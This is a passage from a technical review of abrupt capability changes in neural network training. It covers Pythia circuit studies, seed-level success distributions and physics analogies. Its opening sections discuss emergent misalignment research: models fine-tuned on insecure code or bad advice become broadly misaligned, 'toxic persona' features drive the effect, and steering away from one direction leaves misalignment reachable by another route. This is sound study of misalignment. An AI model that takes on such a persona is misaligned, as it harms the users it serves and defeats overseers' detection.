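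Schreiber and Goldstein saw a similar delay. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code for about 40 steps with two seeds. At step 8 the model had already learned 93 percent of the task with one seed and all of it with the other, yet showed no significant loss of alignment compared with a model trained on secure code. (Their onset depends on a significance test, so asking more questions could have moved it earlier.)

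At a true phase transition, different quantities may peak at different points in a small system, but the peaks converge as the system grows. If the gap between the gradient peak and the behavioral peak shrinks relative to the length of training in larger models, the two peaks may belong to one transition. If the gap persists, they mark separate stages of learning.

### Replications of the bend

Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-1 experiment by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment and saw a spike in the bend measure near step 200. They then trained the same model on good advice and again on bad advice, but the spike did not recur. The measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming better or worse. They concluded that the bend does not reliably track misalignment.

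This weakens the original claim less than it seems to. Rao and colleagues found only one spike in their gradient curves, near step 200, and call it spurious. But Turner and colleagues' account predicts a spike there in the first phase, and an adapter that already contains a harmful direction may not need to learn it again. Rao and colleagues also compared the bend in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a rank-32 adapter trained at a different learning rate. Their gradient curves come from the rank-32 runs too. A direct test would measure the bend, the gradients and the misalignment scores in the same run.

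Rao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, a sequence that resembles a test for hysteresis. The model's apparent dependence on its history was largely an artifact of the dataset, in which the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With those answers, about 40 good examples restored the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

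It is hard to test whether the transition sharpens as adapter rank increases, because the bend in $B$ is well defined only at rank 1. At higher ranks, many pairs of $A$ and $B$ give the same adapter, so $B$ can turn without affecting the model. Researchers would need to track the product of $A$ and $B$ instead.

Rank also changes how much the model learns. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. Every rank-64 adapter also reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, so they attribute the trend to a combination of rank and learning rate. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* instead reports a peak at ranks around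 50, but this pattern is uncertain because overall misalignment rates were only about 2 percent. Rank does not act as a size variable in either study.

Results on model size measure how much misalignment appears, not how sharply it appears. In the same experiment on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Drake and Eberstadt found at most about 2 percent misalignment at any rank, and they say that three sizes are too few to locate an onset. Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning on insecure code consistently caused misalignment in only two of twelve open models, both above 200 billion parameters. But all twelve became misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and Turner and colleagues saw the effect at 0.5 billion parameters. To show that the transition sharpens with size, researchers would have to measure how long the bend lasts relative to the training before it, in models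 that differ only in width.

The outcome depends a good deal on the random seed. In Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison, rank-32 adapters caused misalignment in four of five runs. In the fifth, 0.12 percent of answers were misaligned, the same as after training on secure code. The three other runs in the pooled sample averaged about 4.5 percent. This gap could be a first sign that runs fall into two groups, as they would near a first-order transition, or it could be ordinary variation in a low rate. The activations in the fifth run had still moved further in the harmful direction than those in its control, so some internal change had occurred.

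### A persona the model already has

Studies of the mechanism suggest that fine-tuning largely strengthens something the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues decomposed GPT-4o's activations into millions of features, each a direction associated with a concept. One feature, the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models, where single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent. The paper traces these features to web texts about villains and domination.

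The strength of such a feature is a better candidate for an order parameter than a bend in the path of $B$, because it is causally linked to the behavior, has no built-in cut-off, and has a value at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues found that this strength sometimes revealed misalignment before sampled answers did, much as the circuit for modular addition grew before test accuracy rose.

One feature is unlikely to be the whole mechanism, though. Drake and Eberstadt computed a persona direction from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing it from a misaligned model cut the misalignment rate from 21 to 10 percent. But when they fine-tuned all the parameters on bad medical advice and steered the model away from this direction during training, misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 percent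 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Training apparently produced the same behavior through another mechanism, which could not be detected with an order parameter based on this direction alone.

A cleaner experiment would use the share of bad examples in the training set as the control parameter. Drake and Eberstadt report that Wang and colleagues varied this share in GPT-4o and found that misalignment required about 75 percent bad examples for code but only about 25 percent for health advice. Repeating this in models of several widths, and measuring the persona feature at the end of training, would show whether the boundary sharpens as width increases. The experiment would need many seeds at each setting, and the field has not moved toward using more seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark, covers eight models and thirteen harmful datasets, with one seed for each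 combination.

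## Circuits in the Pythia models across training and size

To see whether circuits form more abruptly in larger models, researchers need language models that differ in little besides size, with checkpoints from throughout training. EleutherAI's Pythia is the public suite that comes closest. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each model: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

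### A family that changes shape

The models share a basic design, but the larger ones are not simply enlargements of the smaller ones:

| Model | Parameters outside the token layers | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Width divided by layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 48 | 85 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 | 43 |
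| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 128 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 384 | 85 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1,440 | 142 |

The models' proportions vary, with the last column ranging from 43 to 142 and both rising and falling as the models get larger. The 1B model is especially awkward because it has fewer layers than the 410M model and fewer heads in total than the 160M model. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, exclude it from their size comparisons, partly because of its shape and partly because it is the only model in the suite that EleutherAI trained in a different number format.

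The peak learning rate also falls as the models grow, from 0.001 to 0.00012. Depth, width, number of heads and learning rate therefore all change across a plot against parameter count, which is why Bi and colleagues rejected parameter count as a size variable. Two pairs are better matched, 410M with 1.4B and 2.8B with 6.9B. The models in each pair have the same numbers of layers and heads but different widths. But their learning rates also differ, and two sizes are too few to establish how a change sharpens with size.

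### Ten seeds at five sizes

The original suite has one run per size. To find out how much chance matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did nine more training runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), bringing the total to ten seeds per size. Each seed changes both the starting parameters and how documents are grouped into batches.

Training progressed similarly at every size and with nearly every seed. Accuracy on the easier multiple-choice tests began to rise around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that induction heads form at about this time, but they did not look for the heads in the repeat runs. The timing of the rise is also approximate, because they measured accuracy at steps 512, 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 but not in between.

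Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, had loss spikes during training and scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on the accuracy tests. Two failures among ten seeds could be the start of a split into two groups, as happens near a first-order transition, but the loss spikes suggest ordinary instability. The failures also occur only at the largest of the five sizes, so these runs can't show whether failures become more common in larger models. Ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model exist, but van der Wal and colleagues report that the checkpoints are not public.

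One of their methods makes a run appear to jump between states even if its parameters drift smoothly. They summarized each checkpoint's parameters in a list of statistics and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned every checkpoint to one of five discrete states. In the 14M model, the transitions come at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000. The last three are nearly evenly spaced, as they would be if the method had cut a steady drift into equal pieces. The states still helped identify the two failed runs, which skipped one of the usual transitions and later returned to earlier states.

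The three smallest models, 14M, 31M and 70M, offer the best chance of a finite-size test. All have six layers and the same peak learning rate, while their width doubles from 128 to 256 to 512. Researchers could treat width as the size variable and training time as the control parameter, and check in all thirty runs whether induction heads form more sharply in wider models. This would be difficult because only one checkpoint, at step 1,000, lies between steps 512 and 2,000.

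### Following circuits through training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used the original suite to follow the circuits behind four simple tasks:

| Task | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone; the model should predict "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
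| Gendered pronouns | The model should refer back to Paul as "he" | Difference between the pronouns' logits |
| Greater-than | A war began in 1732 and ended in 17__; the model should choose a number above 32 | Probability of valid years minus probability of the rest |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" needs "are" | Probability of matching verbs minus probability of the others |

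They treated each model as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them, and an edge connects two nodes when one takes the other's output as input. For each prompt, they prepared a corrupted version that has a different correct answer, for example by having Mary give the drink. They then used a fast method called EAP-IG to estimate how much the score would change if a given edge carried information from the corrupted prompt instead of the original.

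The researchers kept the edges with the largest estimated effects, fed corrupted information through all the others, and measured the share of the model's performance that remained, called the circuit's faithfulness. The circuit at each checkpoint was the smallest set of edges they found with a faithfulness of at least 80 percent. Their search initially covered up to 5 percent of the model's edges. They did this for models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. For larger models, up to 12B, they tested only behavior.

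They then scored the heads in each circuit for four roles. Besides induction heads, they looked for successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, such as Wednesday after Tuesday; name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output; and copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared.

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, regardless of model size, and the ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. Successor heads emerged at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in the ability to identify the indirect object. Copy-suppression heads emerged over the same period, but how quickly and strongly they emerged varied more from model to model.

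Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the pronoun task, all models above 70M learned at roughly the same rate. Models from 410M to 2.8B were the quickest to learn to identify indirect objects, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time the heads take to form limits how fast the models can learn.

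The common timing across sizes is good evidence, but it is coarse because Pythia's checkpoints around this stage are at 1.1, 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 and 8.4 billion tokens. If induction heads formed at 1.2 billion tokens in one model and at 2.0 billion in another, they would first appear in both at the 2.1 billion checkpoint.

Shared training settings may also cause the models to change at similar points in training. Data order is an unlikely cause, because the PolyPythias runs changed it and accuracy still began to rise around step 1,000. The learning-rate schedule is harder to rule out, because the rate rises for the first 1,430 steps, or 3 billion tokens, and was still rising when induction heads appeared. Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment shows only that the schedule is not the whole explanation. Batch size and context size, the two quantities in Aoyama and colleagues' formula for the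 onset, are also the same for every Pythia model, so the formula predicts the same onset for all of them.

### No threshold in size, on easy tasks

Tigges and colleagues found no model size between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters at which these types of head suddenly became possible. Olsson and colleagues had already found the same for induction heads in their own models, and the Pythia results extend that finding to the other three types.

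The only candidate for a threshold is indirect object identification, which the 160M model learned and the 70M model never did. The 160M model has twice as many layers, so the 70M model may have failed because of its depth rather than its parameter count. The comparison also uses only one run of each model. PolyPythias has ten runs at each size, so it would be easy to check whether every 70M run fails.

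The choice of tasks makes the absence of other thresholds less surprising. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that even their smaller models could learn, so they would have excluded any task that required a billion parameters. They warn that harder tasks might show different trends and allow more varied solutions.

They think their results support the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. All Pythia models were trained on the same text, so a given skill would come up equally often for each of them. But the quantization model also predicts that small networks lack the capacity for rare skills, which would then appear only above a certain size. There could still be many such size thresholds for rare skills, even though the researchers found none for common ones such as copying.

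Biderman and colleagues report a "phase change" in Pythia models of 2.8B parameters and above that smaller models largely lack. After 65,000 training steps, the larger models' accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. This is a change in behavior, and it may not involve a new circuit. The repeat runs are also of little use for studying harder tasks, because models up to 410M still scored no better than chance on several of the benchmarks.

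### How the measurements can create a step

Tigges and colleagues plot, for each type of head, the sum of the scores of all heads in the circuit, normalized across checkpoints. A head adds nothing to this sum until it enters the circuit, and then its full score counts. Suppose a head's induction score rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 over six steps, and the head enters the circuit when its score reaches 0.4. The sum then jumps by 0.4 in one step, although the head's score rose by only 0.1.

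The 80 percent rule can cause this kind of late entry. Suppose head A adds 4 units to the logit difference, and head B adds an amount $b$ that grows slowly from zero. Head A alone recovers a share $4/(4+b)$ of the total, which is at least 80 percent until $b$ exceeds 1. The smallest acceptable circuit is therefore A alone until then, and both heads afterward. B would enter earlier under a stricter rule, at about $b = 0.44$ for a 90 percent rule, and later under a looser one.

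Before the model has learned the task, it has no performance for the rule to preserve. If the whole model's logit difference is 0.01, any set of edges that produces 0.008 counts as 80 percent faithful. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that circuits from such early checkpoints are generally not meaningful. The early part of the curve therefore can't show that a mechanism was absent, and a step up from it may only mark when the search began to work.

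Some of the scores have their own cut-offs. A head's name-mover score is the share of names that its output places among the five most likely tokens. A name that rises steadily from tenth place to sixth adds nothing to this score, but counts in full once it reaches fifth. The successor score also requires the right answer to rank above every alternative. The induction score is an average attention weight with no such cut-off, so the curves for induction heads are more trustworthy.

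To reduce these problems, researchers could add up the scores of every head in the model at each checkpoint, without first deciding which heads belong to the circuit. This sum would also include heads that play no part in the task. Reporting it alongside the sum for circuit heads alone would show how much of a step comes from heads entering the circuit.

Heads also drop out of circuits during training. In the 160M model, one head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head weakened late in training just as another took over, much like the induction heads that Xu followed. The model's ability stayed stable throughout.

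To check whether the models' method of solving the task had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each stage of the indirect-object circuit came from heads of the expected types. The shares stayed above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the answer and were generally above 50 percent elsewhere. This is convincing evidence that the method is stable once the circuit exists, but the measurements began only when all the types of head were present, so they can't show how the circuit formed.

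### Different circuits for the same mechanism

A difference in a circuit's edges between two checkpoints does not necessarily mean that the model changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for the same task from five fully trained Pythia models. The model sees five random words followed by a sixth, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and must predict the sixth. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a mixed control, and made three extractions for each condition. They used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and tests the effect, and is slower than EAP-IG.

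The models appear to handle rare and common words with the same computation, even though the circuits for different frequency bands had different edges. When the researchers started from the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band, accuracy on the other bands improved 81 to 97 percent as much as on that band. The edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70M. Swapping internal activations between bands also had the effect expected if the computation were the same. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two different rules.

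Even repeated extractions from the same band disagreed:

| Model | Edges in the graph | Share in the average circuit | Approximate number of edges kept | Overlap between two extractions from the same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.80 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.59 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.45 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.39 |

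In the 1.4B model, two extractions from the same fully trained network share 39 percent of the edges found in either, yet the circuits work equally well. A 39 percent overlap between two checkpoints of that model would therefore be no evidence that training had changed anything. Studies of circuits over time need to repeat the extraction at each checkpoint to measure how much disagreement to expect from the method.

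The table also helps explain why circuits grow with the model. Tigges and colleagues report correlations between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit of 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than. With six model sizes, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so only the greater-than correlation is significant. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' data, the number of edges in the circuit broadly follows the size of the model's graph. The 1B model has both a smaller graph and a smaller circuit than the 160M model, and the 410M model has the largest circuit. A larger circuit in a larger model is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of a more complicated mechanism.

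Both the extraction method and the test of faithfulness affect these sizes. In the models above 70M, EAP-IG circuits recovered only about 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79 to 99 percent. Many studies also use a more lenient test that keeps all of a node's outgoing edges if any of them belongs to the circuit. For the edges common to all five conditions, this test raised the measured accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and 85 points in the 1.4B model. A fixed threshold such as 80 percent may therefore not be comparable across model sizes, and a circuit may seem to pass it suddenly only because the test has become more lenient.

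Pooling models of different sizes can also create misleading trends. Across all five models, the share of edges common to every condition correlated at 0.96 with the share of the graph that the circuit occupied. Within single models, the correlation averaged 0.01, so the pooled figure reflects differences between the models.

### When the order of sizes depends on the measure

Wang and colleagues studied how Pythia's parameters move during training, rather than its circuits. They asked how well a model's recent changes predict its next ones, starting at step 7,000, well after induction heads form. For each group of parameters, they took the part of the next movement that lay outside the directions of the last five and divided its length by the length of the whole movement. A low value means the movement was predictable. By one of their measures, a group is predictable if its value is below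 the 5th percentile of values for randomly assembled groups.

In the 70M model, the number of predictable groups in the attention weights fell from 51 to 3 between steps 19,000 and 20,000, which are neighboring checkpoints. The groups themselves hardly changed, and their median value went from 0.9959 to 0.9952. The apparent discontinuity came from the cut-off set by the random groups, which dropped from 0.994 to 0.720. Wang and colleagues trace this to about 1 percent of the parameters, which moved together by large amounts and dominated the random groups they landed in.

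Even the drop in the cut-off may have had a gradual cause. At step 25,000, the values for random groups formed two clusters, with at least a tenth at or below 0.67 and three quarters at about 0.99 or higher. If the lower cluster grows gradually from 4.9 to 5.1 percent of the groups, the 5 percent cut-off falls abruptly from the upper cluster to the lower one. Tracking the size of the lower cluster across checkpoints would show whether this happened.

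Three of their measures also put the model sizes in different orders. The dates below are in thousands of training steps, and a dash means that they give no date:

| Event | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable groups in the attention weights fall to the chance level and stay there | 43 | 28 | 20 | 71 | 25 | not by 129 |
| More than 5 percent of single rows in some layer's attention weights become predictable | – | – | 20 | 20 | 48 | not by 128 |
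| A fitted predictor's steps fall below half the real length | 58 | 31 | 21 | 15 | 14 | 11 |

Larger models change later or at the same time by the second measure, earlier by the third, and in no consistent order by the first. The order under the first measure also depends on the rule for dating the event. The series for the 160M model touches the chance level at step 12,000 and then recovers, so using the first crossing instead of the lasting one would change that model from the latest of the five dated models to the earliest.

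Comparing models of the same depth does not resolve the disagreement. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, and the wider 1.4B model changes later by the first two measures but earlier by the third. Among the three six-layer models, the wider ones change earlier by both measures that cover them. Each of these dates comes from a single run.

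## Hundreds of random seeds at each model size

A plot of ability against model size usually has one training run per point, so it can't show whether a larger model did better because of its size or because of a lucky random seed. To separate the two, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size in *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They concluded that many sudden gains come from a gradual change in the probability that a run learns a skill. At certain sizes some runs learn it and others don't, and the share that learn it grows steadily with size. The paper appeared at a 2026 machine learning conference as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

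### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

The two main tasks test whether a network can handle problems longer than any it saw in training. In the addition task, networks learn to add numbers of up to 35 digits and are then tested on 40-digit numbers. They write the answer backwards and label the digits, which makes the task easier for transformers. In the counting task, a network that sees 5 and 9 must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Training sequences have up to 30 numbers and test sequences have 60. Both tasks use exact match as the score.

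Zhao and colleagues trained networks from 200 random seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. They also varied width and depth separately, which the Pythia models don't allow. One series of addition networks has six layers and 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, with each head adding 64 to the width. The other has eight heads per layer and 1 to 12 layers. At many of these sizes, the scores fell into two groups, one near zero and one high.

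Suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score zero. If the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6 between two sizes, the mean score rises from 36 to 54 percent, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition networks, where the most common score jumped at one size while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs that scored above 20 percent and the average score of those runs also rose more smoothly, except for a larger step between two and three layers.

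The position of the leap depends partly on the width of the histogram's bars. If failures all score zero and successes spread evenly from 70 to 100 percent, bars 10 points wide divide the successes among three bars, so the most common score stays at zero until three quarters of the runs succeed.

A plot with one run per size will often show a leap too. If five sizes have success chances of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, such a plot shows a single switch from failure to success 57 percent of the time, and luck determines the size at which it appears. In another 41 percent of plots, some larger model fails even though a smaller one succeeded.

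Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two seeds for the counting task, one with a sudden jump across sizes and one with a nearly straight rise. The histograms are better evidence, because these two seeds are the most extreme of 250 and don't show how often either shape occurs. Zhao and colleagues also note that the same seed gives unrelated starting parameters at different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws, not a record of one model growing.

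With 200 runs, the standard error of a success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points, so each rate is well measured. But the claim that the rates change continuously is based on seven widths and eight depths, which could not reveal a small jump between neighboring sizes.

An earlier workshop paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), proposed that depth affects the chance of success, while width improves the runs that succeed. Results on the counting task complicate this. As four-layer networks got wider, their mean score fell and then rose because the chance of success did the same. Among runs that scored above 50 percent, the average improved throughout. From the falling means alone, wider networks would seem worse at counting, when they were only less likely to learn it.

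### Whether the score creates the clusters

Exact match can steepen a curve, and it can also make one broad group of runs look like two. Suppose answers have 40 digits, errors are independent, and the seeds' error rates per digit are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 percent. About 13 percent of seeds would then score below 0.1 and 21 percent above 0.9, but only about 6 percent would score between 0.32 and 0.42. The histogram of scores would have two peaks even though the seeds' error rates formed no separate groups.

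Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the networks without a pass mark. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the network predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all answers. They used the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over the whole sequence would hide them. The addition networks still fell into two groups at the sizes where exact match had shown two, and did so again when the researchers used the lowest probability instead of the highest loss. In the counting task, the failures were more spread out, but a separate hump remained visible in the most clearly divided cases.

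This rules out the pass mark as the whole explanation, but some distortion remains. A loss can't go below zero and a probability can't exceed one, so good runs get similar values on both measures even when the runs differ widely. A histogram of the log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, would be a stricter check.

A histogram can also show two bumps by chance. The usual test for this is Hartigan's dip test, which *Z-Dip* (2025) describes. Let $F(x)$ be the share of runs that score $x$ or less. The test finds the one-peaked distribution $G$ that comes closest to $F$ and measures the largest remaining gap:

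$$\text{dip} = \inf_{G}\,\sup_{x}\,|F(x) - G(x)|.$$

For two tight, well-separated clusters, the dip is about half the share of the smaller one, so it can't exceed 0.25. Significance at the 5 percent level requires a dip of roughly $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ runs. The smaller cluster must therefore contain about 5 runs out of 20, 10 out of 80, or 15 out of 200 for the test to detect it. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments, describes the test as too conservative for small samples. It proposes comparing the dip with the dips of random samples from a one-peaked distribution fitted to the same data.

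A significant dip test result indicates that the distribution of scores has more than one peak. It doesn't show why, and the result can change if the researcher uses log accuracy instead of accuracy.

### A second cluster at a minimum capacity

The second cluster appeared suddenly, although the chance of success rose gradually. In the smallest addition networks, every run failed. When the networks reached three layers in one series, or two heads per layer in the other, some runs succeeded, and these already scored far above the rest. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which runs first succeed as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. That size is well below the one at which most runs succeed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably place the threshold too high.

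They measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one histogram one has to move, and how far, to turn it into another. They compared each size with the largest. For two tight clusters separated by a score difference $s$, the distance is

$$s\,\sqrt{|q-p|},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the success rates at the two sizes. With $s = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, a rise in $p$ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the distance from 0.80 to 0.64. The sharp early drop in the measured distance therefore reflects a large rise in the number of successes within one step of the grid.

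The grid of model sizes is coarse near the threshold, however. Going from one head to two doubles the width and roughly quadruples the number of parameters in the layers, and depth can only change by whole layers. The depth of the threshold is also uncertain. The main analysis puts it at three layers, but an appendix lists two layers among the depths where the addition scores were most clearly divided. Even if none of 200 runs succeeds, the true chance of success could be as high as 1.5 percent.

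A network may also be large enough for a task but fail to learn it in the training time allowed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers to predict rows of colored cells, where each cell's color depends on a small neighborhood in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When they guided the attention heads toward the relevant cells, the same kind of network learned almost immediately. Without that experiment, one might have concluded that the networks were too small.

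The counting task provides better evidence of a real limit. One-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer sequences at every width tried. This limit is in depth, just as an ordinary transformer needs two layers to form induction heads, and it doesn't imply a threshold in the number of parameters.

### Exam questions and grammar

Training a language model from scratch hundreds of times would be expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took an open 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained the whole model further on mixtures of English news and multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this 20 times for each mixture, and 80 times in the revised paper.

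With 5 percent exam questions in the mixture, most runs scored close to zero on the MMLU exam. Guessing would have given 25 percent, but these models did not answer with any of the offered options. With 10 percent, the runs split into a group that still did not follow the format and a group that scored at or above 25 percent. With more than 20 percent, every run beat guessing. The clusters mainly reflect whether a model relearned how to answer such questions, since much of the knowledge was already in the layers that the researchers left alone (the original model scored 39.5 percent). Accuracy also hid some of the structure here, because the loss showed separate groups among runs that all scored near zero.

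A larger Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded in all 20 runs at the 10 percent mixture, where the smaller model had succeeded in only some. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to scale. But they trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so longer training may explain part of the difference. The revised paper reports that the larger model's scores also had two peaks when the share of exam questions varied.

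In the grammar experiment, the two possible solutions are known in advance. Small networks learn to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The test contains only sentences on which the rules disagree, so a network scores about zero if it follows the wrong rule and about 100 percent if it follows the right one. Training the network to also copy statements with a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn, could favor the right rule. As in the other tasks, some seeds gave smooth curves and others gave jumps. The two peaks are partly a consequence of the test's design, but they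 correspond to two identifiable ways of solving the task.

### Fresh training runs

Each Qwen2.5 run starts from a trained model with a new top, so all runs at one size share the same lower layers. This may make them more alike than independent runs would be. The procedure could also create a split that ordinary training doesn't produce, because it removes a skill and makes the model learn it again from a fairly small dataset.

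Baherwani and colleagues avoided this problem by using the PolyPythias models, which include ten seeds per size, each pretrained from scratch. Van der Wal and colleagues had found those runs largely stable on average benchmark scores. The seeds differed much more on individual skills. Some seeds of the smallest models had not learned to complete a repeated sequence of digits by the end of training, while all ten succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned this skill earlier on average. The researchers saw similar trends for completing patterns and identifying indirect objects.

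The skill appeared between neighboring checkpoints, along with new attention patterns in several heads. To test whether these patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention weights of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the change and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the gain with the rest of the earlier model unchanged, so the new patterns were enough to bring out the skill.

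This supports the claim that chance decides which small models learn a skill, and it does so without any reinitialized layers. It is a weaker test of whether scores form clusters, because Baherwani and colleagues count a run as successful if the right token is the most likely one on a single prompt, so each run can only pass or fail. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true success rate of about 70 percent. All the models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are fairly elementary.

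The results also suggest that some of the failed runs may only be learning late. Suppose a skill appears abruptly in every run, at times spread evenly between steps 50,000 and 250,000. If training stops at step 143,000, as it does for Pythia, 46 percent of the runs will have the skill. The scores will form two clusters even though every run would eventually reach the same solution. A larger model that learns faster will have a higher success rate at the same step. Training the failed runs for longer would show whether they are late or have settled on a different solution.

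### What two clusters prove

Two clusters can come from coexistence at a first-order transition, but they can also occur near a continuous one, and physicists have mistaken one kind of transition for the other. *Critical behavior of O(2)xO(N) symmetric models* gives the four-state Potts model as an example, which resembles the standard magnet model but has four possible states at each site. Mathematicians have proved that its transition is continuous, but *Phase transitions in the frustrated Ising model on the square lattice* (2012) reports two peaks even on lattices 512 sites across. The peaks slowly approach each other as the lattice grows, and the dip between them hardly deepens. In a related model, two peaks appeared on lattices about 1,000 sites across but were gone at 2,000.

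The opposite mistake, missing a real transition, is also possible. In *Three-dimensional monopole-free CP(N-1) models* (2020), some first-order transitions were so weak that two peaks were visible only on the largest lattices. In one case the peaks were 15 percent higher than the valley between them.

The way the valley changes with size is a more reliable sign. In *Phase transitions in a lattice population model*, Windus and Jensen describe a test that uses the logarithm of the ratio of peak to valley. At a first-order transition in two dimensions, this logarithm grows in proportion to the width of the lattice. If the ratio is 3 on one lattice, it is about 9 on a lattice twice as wide and 81 on one four times as wide. At a continuous transition, the logarithm stays constant.

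For training runs, even a deepening valley would not be decisive, because it could also mean that larger networks settle more cleanly into one of two solutions. Windus and Jensen's own model shows how such solutions can produce clusters without the system being at a transition. In it, animals on a grid die at random and need a neighbor to reproduce. In the simplest version of the theory, which treats the population as well mixed, it dies out if its density falls below

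$$\rho_c = \frac12\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{4p_d}{p_b(1-p_d)}}\right),$$

where $p_d$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities of death and birth. With $p_b = 0.5$, the critical density is 12 percent at $p_d = 0.05$, 22 percent at 0.08 and 33 percent at 0.10. If many populations start at random densities, spread evenly from 0 to 1, those are the shares that die out, and the others settle at a high density. The outcomes form two clusters throughout this range, and the success rate changes gradually. The transition itself is at $p_d = 0.111$, above which every population dies.

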